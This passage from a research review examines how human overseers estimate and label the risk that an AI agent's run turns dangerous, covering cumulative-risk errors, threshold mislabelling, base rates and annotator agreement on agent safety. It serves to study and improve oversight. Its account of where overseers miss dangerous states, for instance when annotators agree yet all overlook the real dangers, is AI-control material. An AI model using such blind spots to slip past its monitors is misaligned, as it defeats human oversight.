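In the first experiment, 40 students judged 36 such cases without feedback, then 60 more with the correct answer shown after each, then the original 36 again along with five new ones. Half of the students worked on a version with the same numbers and rule, but about the amount of a substance in a patient's blood instead of risk. Before the feedback, most students' answers leaned towards the average. They underestimated the chance of at least one error and overestimated the chance of none, just as Bar-Hillel's participants had. Practice reduced the typical error (the root-mean-square deviation from the correct answer) from 23 percentage points to 9.

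However, the students who estimated the chance of at least one error improved without learning the rule. Juslin and colleagues fitted each student's answers with a model in which the answer is a fixed fraction of the sum of the four numbers, so 0.25 is averaging and 1 is adding. These students' median fraction rose from 0.58 before practice to 0.83 afterwards. Most were still adding, but had learned to take something off the total. A few added up to a ceiling of about 70%, having noticed that the correct answers never went higher. Some students started to multiply, but only when they saw the chance of success at each step and the story was about risk.

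Taking a fixed share of the sum worked because the practice and test cases were similar, but it would mislead an overseer if the number of steps changed. Suppose she has learned to report 80% of the sum. For our agent with a per-step risk of 1%, she would report 16% over 20 steps instead of the correct 18.2%, and 80% over 100 steps instead of 63.4%. Feedback on short horizons may therefore teach her a rule that is inaccurate on long ones.

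The second experiment, with another 40 students, included easier cases in which only one or two steps could go wrong. Students still underestimated the chance of at least one error at first, but after 30 cases with feedback they slightly overestimated it.

For the third experiment, Juslin and colleagues changed the numbers so that adding would be correct. They replaced each probability p with a risk score:

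s = −100 × log₂(1 − p)

The chances of staying safe multiply across independent steps, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so these scores add up exactly. A 50% risk scores 100. A 1% risk per step scores 1.45, so 20 such steps score 29.0, which converts back to a total risk of 18.2%. A 10% threshold scores 15.2. An overseer using this scale would only have to add up her scores and check whether they reach 15.2, which takes eleven steps at 1% risk each.

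Students who used the scores did better than those who used percentages, both before and after practice, and after practice their errors were close to zero. Showing each risk as a coloured bar did not help. But only 12 students used the scores, and before practice they too leaned towards averaging, so the new scale was not enough by itself. They also received a score for each step, whereas an overseer would have to come up with the scores, and few people have a feel for what a risk of 1.45 on a logarithmic scale means. McCloy and colleagues kept ordinary numbers and improved people's answers by changing the wording of the question.

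### Why some studies find underestimation and others overestimation

De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, asked people about the risk of flooding over long periods. One group of respondents severely underestimated the risk, and the other moderately overestimated it. *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, a conference summary of the work, describes the study as an online survey that randomly assigned people to judge the risks first or make choices about them first. People who underestimated the risk also made riskier choices.

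We would expect these two groups if some people average the yearly risks and others add them. If a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 26%. Someone who averages would answer 1%, which is far too low, and someone who adds would answer 30%, which is slightly too high. If half the people use each shortcut, their mean answer is 15.5%. A researcher who looked only at the mean would report that people underestimate cumulative risk, although half of them overestimated it. In *Narrative visualizations*, Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025) raise the same possibility about the average underestimation found in earlier research.

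The researchers' own materials show how natural it is to add risks. They told participants that if 4% of a community has COVID-19, a Thanksgiving dinner for ten carries a 40% risk of transmission, which is ten times 4%. If the guests' infections were independent, the chance that at least one guest was infected would be 33.5%. It would probably be lower still for guests who live together, because they tend to catch the virus from each other.

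The wording of the task affects which shortcut people use. Adding is easy when people are shown the chance of an error at each step. It doesn't work with chances of success, because four chances of 95% add up to 380%, but averaging them still gives a plausible number. This may be part of the reason Doyle's participants did worse on questions about avoiding an event. Practice also matters, since the students in Juslin and colleagues' second experiment went from underestimating to overestimating within about an hour of work on the same kind of problem.

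People can also be wrong about the risk of a single step. Ela (2017) writes that young adults tend to overestimate the chance of pregnancy from having unprotected sex once and underestimate it from doing so repeatedly. These errors can cancel out. For example, an overseer might believe the risk per step is 5% when it is really 1%. If she also ignores the number of steps, she will estimate the total risk as 5% however many there are. That is almost exactly right for 5 steps, where the true risk is about 4.9%, but far too low for 20 steps, where it is about 18%.

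An organisation with several overseers therefore can't correct all their estimates in the same way. Raising every estimate would improve the accuracy of overseers who average the per-step risks but worsen that of overseers who add them. Engineers would first have to find out how each overseer reaches her estimate, for instance by giving her a few problems with known per-step risks.

### When steps depend on each other

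So far we have assumed that the steps are independent. Suppose instead we know only that each of 20 steps, taken separately, has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and that the agent continues after a dangerous step, so one run can contain several. The chance that a run contains at least one dangerous step then depends on how often dangerous steps occur in the same runs.

If they always coincide, one run in a hundred is dangerous at all 20 steps and the rest are never dangerous. The total is 1%. If they never coincide, each step's 1% falls in different runs, and the total is 20%. In general, the total is at least the largest single-step chance and at most the sum:

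max(p₁, …, pₖ) ≤ total ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

Real systems probably fall between these limits. For example, an agent might misread its instructions in one run out of ten. In those runs it has a 10% chance of doing something dangerous at each step, and in the other runs it has no chance. Across all runs, the chance at each step is again 1%, but the chance of at least one dangerous action in 20 steps is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or 8.8%.

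| How the dangers fall | Chance of danger within 20 steps | Label at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same runs | 1.0% | safe |
| Only in the one run in ten that starts with a misreading | 8.8% | safe |
| Independently at each step | 18.2% | dangerous |
| Never two in the same run | 20.0% | dangerous |

An overseer who is told "1% at every step" cannot know which of these labels is correct. She can be sure only if the risks add up to less than the threshold, in which case the state is safe, or if the risk at a single step reaches the threshold, in which case it is dangerous. Adding is still useful because, if the step risks are correct, any state it labels safe is safe, however failures at different steps depend on one another.

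Each per-step risk is the probability of danger at that step given that none has occurred yet, so the formula for risks that vary from step to step gives the right total even when steps depend on each other. When they do, the risks change during the run. For the agent that sometimes misreads its instructions, the risk starts at 1%. It falls to 0.37% after ten steps without danger and to 0.15% by the twentieth step, because the agent has probably understood the task. An overseer who keeps using 1% will overestimate the danger.

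In other situations the risk rises with each step. In *Are choices based on conditional or conjunctive probabilities* (Haffke and Hübner, 2020), people played a card game with eight winning cards and one losing card. One winning card was already face up, and players could keep turning over cards for points or stop and keep what they had. Players who turned over the losing card lost their points for that round. The chance that the next card was the losing one rose from 1 in 8 to 1 in 7, then to 1 in 6. The chance of hitting it within three cards is 37.5%, or three times 1 in 8. Adding the starting risk once for each card is correct here because the losing card can turn up only once.

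In five experiments, players were more willing to take another card if the round began with several cards already face up than if they had turned those cards themselves, even though the remaining cards and the risk were the same. Haffke and Hübner interpret this as people basing their first choice on the risk of the next card alone and later choices on the risk of the whole series, including the cards they have already turned safely. If overseers do something similar, one who has followed an agent for 50 steps will think it closer to failure than a colleague who has just been shown the same state. The horizon counts only future steps, so past successes should affect the answer only as evidence about the system. However, the experiments measured choices rather than estimates, so the players may have known the odds and become more careful for some other reason.

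Runs that end at the first disaster can confuse even specialists. McCloy and colleagues discuss three rounds of Russian roulette with bullets in two of six chambers. If the player spins the cylinder before each shot, each shot has a one-in-three chance of killing the player, and the chance of death over the three rounds is 19/27, or 70%. McCloy and colleagues instead get 7/15, or 47%, because they count seven ways of dying and eight of surviving and treat all fifteen as equally likely. In fact, death at the first shot has a chance of 1/3, while each way of surviving has a chance of 1/27. The correct figure is the same as the chance of at least one harmful event in three independent trials that all take place, so an overseer can use the same rule for an agent that stops at its first failure.

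### Short and long horizons

When the per-step risk is constant and small, doubling the horizon nearly doubles the probability of danger. Some people in Doyle's experiments gave the one-year figure for every period, ignoring the horizon even though the question was mostly about it.

Tversky and Kahneman describe a similar result in a task that needed no calculation. People read short accounts of practice lessons given by student teachers. One group rated the quality of each lesson compared with others, and another predicted how good each teacher would be five years later. The two groups' judgements were identical. The second group must have known that one lesson says little about a career, but they seem to have answered the easier question of how good the lesson was. An overseer asked about the next 5 steps or the next 50 might likewise report how bad the present state looks.

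Experienced forecasters may make this error too. Winkler and Murphy's forecasters in Hartford gave twelve-hour rain probabilities that were low compared with their six-hour ones, whether or not traces of rain were counted. They may not have raised their estimates enough for the longer period, or they may have defined rain differently for the two periods, so the evidence is weak.

The best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project took time into account when they lowered their estimates of the probability of a deadly confrontation at sea. At a constant rate, a 20% chance over four months equals a 5.4% chance over one month, so a forecaster who began at 20% should have lowered that estimate by almost three-quarters when one month was left. But these forecasters had a calendar to remind them of the time left, and they were revising an earlier estimate. It may be harder to look at one state and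 give suitable probabilities for two different horizons.

An overseer can be right to give similar answers for short and long horizons. Suppose an agent is about to run a command that has a 15% chance of wiping a disk, and everything it will do afterwards is harmless. The chance of danger is then 15% within one step and 15% within 20. Checking the overseer's answers for contradictions cannot show whether she has noticed that all the risk is in the next step or has ignored k, because a probability can consistently stay the same as the horizon grows. Only reruns could show which is true.

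### Calculating a risk and judging a scene

Nearly all the experiments on combining risks gave people the risk of each step, or the contents of the bag or the pack of cards, and tested how they used that information. An overseer looking at a warehouse or reading an agent's transcript has no such figures and may never think about single steps at all. A forecaster can put the chance of rain in the next twelve hours at 30% without combining twelve hourly figures, and the US Weather Bureau's forecasts for whole periods were well calibrated. The experiments therefore show what is likely to happen if an overseer tries to build up her answer from individual steps in her head, but they do not show that overseers will average or add risks in practice.

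One remedy is to divide the work, with the overseer judging the per-step risk and a computer doing the arithmetic. This gets rid of the shortcuts, but it makes her estimate much more delicate. Here is what happens over 20 steps when the true per-step risk is 1%:

| Her estimate of the per-step risk | Computed chance of danger within 20 steps | Label at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | safe |
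| 1% (correct) | 18.2% | dangerous |
| 2% | 33.2% | dangerous |

To label states correctly at this threshold, she has to know whether the per-step risk is above or below 0.53%. Friedman and colleagues found that, on a typical question, most forecasters gained no accuracy by distinguishing between probabilities under 14%, so few overseers are likely to be able to tell which side of 0.53% a risk falls on. The computer would also need information about how the risk changes from step to step. In the Matplotlib run that Shen and colleagues examined, nearly all the loss came at a single step, so a constant rate would not describe it.

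Dividing the work between a computer and an overseer makes more sense when the per-step risk comes from data, as in the monitor that Wang and colleagues built from recorded runs. The computer can then calculate the total risk over the set number of steps, and the overseer can adjust it for what she sees in the state. De La Maza and colleagues found that people made better judgements and choices about flooding when given the risk for the whole period instead of the yearly risk.

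## Turning a probability into a yes or no

A yes-or-no label records only whether the overseer's estimate reaches the threshold α, so a large error doesn't always change the label. Suppose α is 10%. If a state's true risk is 0.1%, she can estimate it at 5%, 50 times the true value, and still label it correctly. An estimate of 11% for a state with a 9% risk is much more accurate but gives the wrong label.

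### Errors near the threshold

*Noise in Cognition* describes a similar perceptual task, in which someone glimpses a display of dots and says whether their number is above or below some limit. She makes an unspoken estimate, with some random error, and compares it with the limit. The closer the estimate is to the limit, the more her answers vary from one occasion to the next.

How often an overseer mislabels a state depends on the size of her errors. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is a convenient scale for measuring them. It is 0 for a probability of 50%, −2.20 for 10% and −2.94 for 5%. *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments* (Budescu and Johnson, 2011) uses log-odds because its model of calibration is a straight line on this scale. The scale also suits low probabilities, because mistaking 1% for 2% is about as large an error on it as mistaking 10%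 for 18%.

Suppose the overseer's estimate, in log-odds, is the true value plus a random error that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two-thirds of her estimates for a state with a 5% chance of danger will then fall between 1.9% and 12.5%. She says "dangerous" when her estimate reaches α, which happens with probability

Φ(ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(α/(1 − α)))

where p is the true chance of danger and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For p = 5% and α = 10%, the difference in brackets is −0.75, so she mislabels the state about 23% of the time. For p = 1% it is −2.40, and she mislabels the state less than 1% of the time. With a different standard deviation, the difference is divided by that number:

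| True chance of danger | Wrong label at α = 10% | How often, SD 0.44 | How often, SD 1 | How often, SD 1.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | dangerous | under 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| 5% | dangerous | 4.5% | 22.7% | 26.8% |
| 9% | dangerous | 39.6% | 45.4% | 46.2% |
| 15% | safe | 14.7% | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| 20% | safe | 3.3% | 20.9% | 25.1% |
| 50% | safe | under 0.1% | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The values 0.44 and 1.21 come from an experiment in *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability* (Khaw, Stevens and Woodford, 2021). Eleven people each watched 10,000 draws of red and green rings from a box on a screen and used a slider to show the chance that the next ring would be green. The mixture in the box changed from time to time without warning. Khaw and colleagues compared the participants' answers with the best estimates possible from the same draws. The random errors had a standard deviation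 of 0.44 for the most consistent person and 1.21 for the least consistent. An overseer reading an agent's transcript has no repeated draws to count, so her errors may be larger.

Some participants also gave answers that were too close to 50% and others gave answers that were too extreme, and ten sessions of practice did not correct either bias. The biases nearly cancelled out in the group average, which made the group look accurate. For an event with a 5% chance, the fitted model gives a typical answer of 21% for one participant and 0.6% for another. As overseers with α = 10%, the first would usually call a state dangerous even if its true risk was below 1%, while the second would usually do so only if the risk was at least about 21%.

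### When dangerous states are rare

The value of a "dangerous" label also depends on how many states are dangerous to begin with. Suppose that 2% of states are dangerous, and that an overseer recognises 90% of them but also labels 10% of the safe states dangerous. For 1,000 states, her labels would be:

| | She says "dangerous" | She says "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous states | 18 | 2 | 20 |
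| Safe states | 98 | 882 | 980 |

She says "dangerous" 116 times and is right 18 times, or about 16%. Her "safe" labels are right 99.8% of the time. Overall she labels 90% of the states correctly, but someone who called every state safe without looking would get 98% right.

Learn-pCTL discards any rule that contradicts a single label, so it could hardly use these labels. If it received four of her "dangerous" examples at random, the chance that all four were correct would be about one in 1,700. If engineers can rerun the system, they could check just the 116 states she flagged instead of all 1,000, but they would miss the two dangerous states she called safe.

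A false-alarm rate measured on one set of states may not hold for another. Suppose the 20 dangerous states each have a 50% chance of danger. For the overseer whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, about 71% of "dangerous" labels will be right if the 980 safe states each have a 1% chance, but only about 8% will be right if they each have a 5% chance, even though she judges risk equally well in both cases.

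### Sensitivity and the cut-off

An overseer's label depends on her caution as well as on how well she judges risk. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates the two. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of dangerous states that a person labels dangerous, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of safe states that she labels dangerous. Her sensitivity is

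d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z is the inverse of Φ. Someone who guesses has a sensitivity of 0. The overseer with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a sensitivity of 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56.

The cut-off is the estimated risk at which a person starts to say "dangerous". An overseer who follows her instructions uses α. The next table shows what happens if she uses other cut-offs, when her errors have a standard deviation of 1 and she sees only states with a 20% or a 5% chance of danger:

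| Her cut-off | 20% states she labels dangerous (hits) | 5% states she labels dangerous (false alarms) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 98.2% | 70.3% | 1.56 |
| 10% | 79.1% | 22.7% | 1.56 |
| 30% | 29.5% | 1.8% | 1.56 |

Her sensitivity is the same in every row because her estimates are equally good. Only her willingness to say "dangerous" has changed.

She may have sensible reasons for using a cut-off other than α. Suppose that letting a run continue until it reaches danger costs her M, and that stopping a run that would have ended well costs her A. If the chance of danger is p, saying "safe" costs her p × M on average and saying "dangerous" costs her (1 − p) × A. Saying "dangerous" is cheaper when

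p > A/(A + M)

A cut-off of 10% therefore suits an overseer for whom a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Her best cut-off is 1% if she expects a miss to be 99 times as bad, and 50% if she expects the two to be equally bad. The supervisors who stopped robots early may have been weighing the two errors in this way. But the instruction sets the cut-off at 10% regardless of how bad each error would be for the overseer.

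Rewarding overseers for the share of labels they get right can push the cut-off the other way. When only 2% of states are dangerous, an unsure overseer will usually be right if she says "safe". People also tend to miss rare targets in long viewing sessions, which can lower the hit rate for a different reason.

Engineers could compare an overseer's labels with reruns from a sample of states to find out whether her sensitivity or her cut-off is at fault. If her cut-off is wrong, they can ask for her estimates and apply α themselves. If her sensitivity is low, changing the cut-off only exchanges misses for false alarms.

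### Causes of death

Research on risk perception offers some clues about which way an overseer's estimates or cut-off might move. In one of its best-known studies, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution killed 1,000. Some of the first group's average estimates were:

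| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimated that of common ones. This finding bears directly on an overseer's estimates because it concerns how people judge frequency, not how they choose. Her errors may also be hard to correct with a warning. In a further experiment, the researchers told people that publicity and vivid memories could mislead them, but their answers did not improve.

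This result is easy to misapply to AI systems. The first group overestimated causes of death that killed fewer than about 800 people a year in a population of 205 million, or one in 256,000, and underestimated those that killed more. A risk of one in a thousand is far above that level, so it falls in the range people underestimated. The crossover may also depend on the items in the list and the reference number people are given. In the group told the number of deaths from electrocution, the crossover was at about 250 deaths, and estimates were lower for 34 of the 41 causes. People probably anchored their answers on the number they had heard, so the study cannot show at what level of risk an overseer would start to underestimate.

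Lichtenstein and colleagues also concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes, such as homicide, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes, perhaps because of news coverage. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested this conclusion on the original data and on later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media overrepresented dramatic causes in all three data sets, but people overestimated them only in the original one. Their estimates were more closely related to deaths among people they knew. Pachur compared the order in which people ranked the causes, so his results do not show whether people overestimate the numbers for rare causes. If overseers are similar, failures they or their colleagues have seen may influence them more than failures in the news.

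### Dread and severity

Paul Slovic, one of the researchers in the causes-of-death study, also worked with colleagues to ask people how risky they thought various activities and technologies were. People gave higher ratings to hazards that they dreaded or that seemed unfamiliar. Experts rated nuclear power as much less risky than other people did, but rated X-rays and swimming as more risky.

These ratings are neither probabilities nor choices. Someone can call nuclear power very risky because an accident would be terrible, even if they think one is unlikely. A high rating does not prove that they have misjudged the chance of harm. For oversight, the finding mainly shows that the wording of the question matters. If engineers ask an overseer whether a state is "risky" instead of whether its chance of danger is at least 10%, she may answer based on how bad the outcome would be.

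It is less clear whether a severe outcome also seems more probable. In the causes-of-death study, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked a separate group how many people typically die in a single episode of each cause. Six of the seven causes with the highest ratings were among the ten that people overestimated most, relative to the general trend. This result again concerns judged frequency rather than probability. Severity may also not be the reason for it, because floods and tornadoes differ from asthma in many ways besides how many people they kill at once. Pachur did not find the same pattern for dramatic causes in later data, which further weakens this evidence.

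A person who fears underestimating a serious risk may deliberately report a higher probability than she believes, as the rain forecasters in Salt Lake City may have done. Her reports would then make severe outcomes seem more probable even if her beliefs were accurate. Asking for a label instead of a number does not solve the problem, because she can lower her cut-off. An overseer might use a cut-off of 3% when an agent could delete a hospital's records and 10% when it could delete a draft, even if the instructions were the same for both.

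Emotion can affect estimates too. *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions* reports an experiment in which people put in an emotional state associated with feeling in control gave higher probabilities to unlikely combinations of events than people in the opposite state. This does not fit a simple account in which fear inflates small probabilities, but the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.05).

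The setting can change people's choices even when they know the probability. In *Exaggerated Risk*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2009) gave one group of students choices such as paying £20 for insurance or taking a 1% chance of losing luggage worth £400. Another group chose between gambles such as a certain loss of £20 and a 1% chance of losing £400. As the stated probability rose, the share of cautious choices fell from 100% to 60% for insurance and from 90% to 17% for the gambles.

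Kusev and colleagues attribute the difference to memories of real losses, which make people treat stated probabilities as if they were higher. People may instead like being insured. Choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and each group in this experiment had only 15 students. Either way, showing an overseer the correct probability might not be enough to make her apply α.

### Risks people read about and risks they experience

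An overseer can learn about a system's failures from a report or by watching it run. Hertwig and Wulff (2021) write in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* that the way people learn about a risk affects how they act on it. In their example, people choose between losing 3 units of money for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read these odds choose the certain loss, while most who learn them by sampling outcomes choose the gamble, as though the rare loss mattered less.

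For rare outcomes with a probability of 5% or lower, this description–experience gap averages 13.3 percentage points. When one option is safe and the other risky, as in the example, it averages 18.7 points across all probabilities. The gap arises partly because a small sample often contains no rare events. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that if a vaccine causes a seizure in two of every 10,000 children, a doctor would have to give 3,466 doses to have an even chance of seeing one.

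A bad experience can make people more cautious. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who braked, accelerated and turned more gently for at least two months after a severe collision, then became less careful again. An overseer who has watched hundreds of safe runs might let too many dangerous states pass, then label too many states dangerous after a serious failure.

The gap concerns people's choices, and their probability estimates can suggest the opposite. Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, had students choose repeatedly between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 15% chance of losing 20. The students saw the results of both options each time. They chose the gamble more than half the time, as if they underestimated the chance of the large loss, but on average they estimated that chance at more than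 15%.

Most of the students were looking for a pattern in random outcomes. Just after a large loss, they thought another was unlikely and took the gamble, then gradually came to expect one. Since they usually expected no loss, they usually gambled. Their estimates varied widely, and the scale leaves more room above 15% than below it, so their errors raised the average. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) had earlier pointed out the role of random error in such contradictions in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*. In the log-odds model with a standard deviation of 1, for example, the average estimate for a 15% risk is about 19%, even though an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

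The students remembered the past well. When Szollosi and colleagues asked how many large losses they had seen, the groups' average answers were between 14.6 and 15.5, and the correct number was 18. Paying students for accuracy improved their estimates, and the best estimates came from a group that was paid only for estimating and made no choices. An overseer might also estimate better if someone else decided whether to stop the agent. However, that group could also earn more for accuracy than the others, so the experiment does not show how much it helped to make no choices.

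Two runs from the same state are independent, so an overseer would make the same mistake if she thought a failure in one run made the next one safer.

### Thresholds of one in a thousand or less

For some harms, a 10% chance is far too high. If α is 0.1% and the horizon is 20 steps, a constant risk of about one in 20,000 per step is enough to make a state dangerous. An overseer who watched runs from a state at this threshold would need to see 693 of them to have an even chance of seeing a failure, so she would have to rely mostly on descriptions or on reasoning about what could go wrong.

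A low threshold is harder for the overseer to apply only if her errors in log-odds are larger when the risks are low. If their standard deviation were still 1, she would wrongly label a state with a 0.05% risk as dangerous about 24% of the time at α = 0.1%, which is about the same as her error rate for a 5% risk at α = 10%.

Khaw and colleagues' experiment cannot show this, because they counted answers of 0% as 1% to calculate log-odds. Friedman and colleagues' results for low probabilities are discouraging, since most forecasters' fine distinctions added no accuracy on a typical question. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* notes that people are often better at telling apart two proportions near 0 or near 1 than two near the middle. For instance, the difference between 99% and 100% seems larger to them than the difference between 50% and 51%. But those people were comparing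 numbers given to them, while an overseer has to produce the number herself.

The causes-of-death study provides closer evidence, because nearly all the yearly risks in it were below one in a thousand. In another part of the study, 111 students and 77 members of a civic organisation saw pairs of causes and said which was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year. They generally chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, so people can sometimes tell very small risks apart. But only 42% of the students chose asthma over tornadoes, even though asthma killed about 21 times as many people, and only 37% chose lightning over botulism, even though lightning killed 52 times as many.

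An overseer with a threshold needs to know more than which of two risks is larger. The numerical estimates can be used to test this, by treating each cause of death as a state and asking whether people's average estimate puts it on the correct side of a threshold. For the group that heard about motor vehicle accidents, leaving out that cause, the results are:

| Threshold (yearly risk) | Causes at or above it | Of these, wrongly placed below | Causes below it | Of these, wrongly placed at or above |
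|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 7 | 29 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 19 | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 7 |

The group would have called every cause safe, including heart disease and cancer, with a cutoff of one in a thousand. A cutoff of one in a million would have made it call more than half of the safe causes dangerous. It did best at one in 100,000, but that may be luck, since a different reference number would have moved the estimates. The estimates are also averages of 39 people's answers, and a single person's would usually be less accurate.

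The participants in the experiment knew something about most of the causes from ordinary life, and an overseer of a new AI system would know less about how it fails. But she could study one system closely, and none of the participants had trained for the task. Researchers could test this ability directly by asking overseers to sort states with failure rates above and below 0.1%, though each state would need thousands of reruns.

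## Agreement, attention and pooling among annotators

Any one overseer makes mistakes, so an organisation may ask several people to label the same states and trust the labels they agree on. Agreement is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the same thing can mislead everyone who reads the record.

### Agreement beyond chance

When danger is rare, two people who say "safe" almost every time will agree almost every time, even if they never read a state. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

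κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two overseers label 100 states:

| | B says "dangerous" | B says "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says "dangerous" | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A says "safe" | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 92 of the 100 states. If each had assigned her six "dangerous" labels at random, they would have agreed on 88.7% of states on average (0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94). Kappa is therefore only 0.29. If each had labeled 50 states dangerous, with the same agreement on 92, kappa would be 0.84.

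Neither figure depends on which states are really dangerous. Suppose six of the 100 states are dangerous, but both overseers instead flag the six others in which the agent is about to delete a folder of downloaded packages. The deletion looks alarming but is harmless, since the agent can download the packages again. Kappa is then 1, although the overseers have missed every dangerous state.

### People labelling AI agents

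The most detailed evidence on how much annotators agree about agents comes from computer security. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave agents permission to attack test websites but put some hosts, data or actions off limits. The most direct route to each goal crossed one of these boundaries. Five professional penetration testers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, then labelled all 4,897 actions from 100 runs as in or out of scope.

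All five testers gave the same label to 88.1% of the actions. Because only 7.7% of actions were violations, much of this agreement could have arisen by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two people, was 0.64. For pairs of testers, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.76. Caldwell and colleagues also compared each tester with the majority of the other four, using the F1 score. This score combines the share of the tester's flags that the majority also flagged and the share of the majority's flags that the tester found. The average was 0.78 out of 1, so even experts often differed about which actions were violations.

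The testers agreed less about whole runs. The companion paper *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) counted a run as a violation for a given tester if she had flagged at least one action in it. The five testers were unanimous on 68 of the 100 runs. They disagreed on 17 of the 74 runs that the majority considered violations and on 15 of the 26 that the majority considered in scope. A single flag from one tester breaks unanimity on a clean run, and a long run contains many actions that a tester could flag. Overseers who judge whether danger will arise at any point within k steps face the same kind of question, so they may also disagree more as k grows.

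*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) found much higher agreement on a much simpler question. An agent received a one-line request, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam, and a workspace of three items. It had to either act or ask a question, and an overseer should intervene if it asked when the request was already clear. Two people judged 60 recorded episodes in each of two studies, and their verdicts agreed with a rule-based overseer's (kappa of 0.90 or more). One of the two was the paper's first author, and in one study the episode names accidentally revealed the right answer, though the author reported not noticing.

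Customer-service calls leave more room for interpretation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had three trained annotators score 242 conversations between customers and voice agents. The annotators differed moderately on safety and most on how well the agent reached its goal after mishearing the customer and how many turns it took to recover. In one set of telecom calls, their average counts of recovery turns were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. Human safety scores for the telecom calls were three to six times as high as those of two LLM judges. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models were inconsistent about calls that the agent passed to a human, sometimes treating the transfer as a safe choice and sometimes as a failure. The annotators' figures are averages over many calls, so they could match even if the annotators disagreed about individual calls.

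Other studies report how often annotators gave identical answers about finished runs. *LPS-Bench* (2026) and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) asked about safety, *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) asked whether the agent had passed its test, and *AgentBoundary* (2026) asked about risk and helpfulness.

| Study | Question | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| *LPS-Bench* | Did the run meet a safety criterion written for that case? | 97.2% |
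| *AgentBoundary* | How risky were the agent's tool calls? | 91.5% |
| *MM-ToolSandBox* | Did the agent pass? | 89.3% |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | Did the agent respect the stated limits? | 80.0% |
| *AgentBoundary* | How helpful was the agent? | 49.6% |

These percentages are hard to compare because chance agreement depends on how common each answer is. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, 44% of runs passed, and 89.3% agreement gave a kappa of 0.78. The same agreement would give a kappa of only 0.25 at the security study's 7.7% violation rate.

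People also agree more about the type of harm than about how the agent failed. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs. They matched the final labels for type of harm in 80% to 88% of runs, but for how the agent failed in only 60% to 72%. An overseer needs to know how earlier failures happened to predict the next one.

Nearly all these annotators judged what an agent had already done. The penetration testers were closest to an overseer's position because they saw the record only up to each proposed action, but they judged whether that action broke a rule, not what would follow from it. Forecasters must read the same record and also judge how the agent will act and how chance will affect the outcome, so overseers would probably agree with one another less than these annotators did.

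### What disagreement can mean

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. In one of Zavattari and colleagues' studies, an annotator pressed the wrong key for three of 60 episodes. Correcting those three raised kappa from 0.79 to 0.92.

More care will not remove disagreement caused by an unclear rule. The few remaining disputes in that study all involved questions in which the agent offered the user an option that made no sense, a case the rules did not cover. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents respond to risk, dropped four samples because the situation was ambiguous and four more because several labels were defensible. *LPS-Bench* left out its six disputed runs when it compared people with an automatic judge. Leaving out such cases makes the labels look more reliable than an overseer's would be, because an overseer has to label the ambiguous states too.

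People may also agree about the facts and weigh them differently, or a case may be uncertain. Single labels don't distinguish these situations. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a study in which annotators divided 100% among three possible causes of an agent's failure: misreading the screen, choosing the wrong place on it to act, and faulty reasoning. Two annotators who both think misreading and faulty reasoning are equally likely would give the same distribution, but they would disagree half the time if each had to name one cause.

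Asking overseers for a probability as well as a label separates the causes in a similar way. Here are three overseers' answers about three states, with α = 10%:

| State | Overseer A | Overseer B | Overseer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14%, dangerous | 15%, safe | 14%, dangerous |
| 2 | 9%, safe | 11%, dangerous | 10%, dangerous |
| 3 | 3%, safe | 4%, safe | 60%, dangerous |

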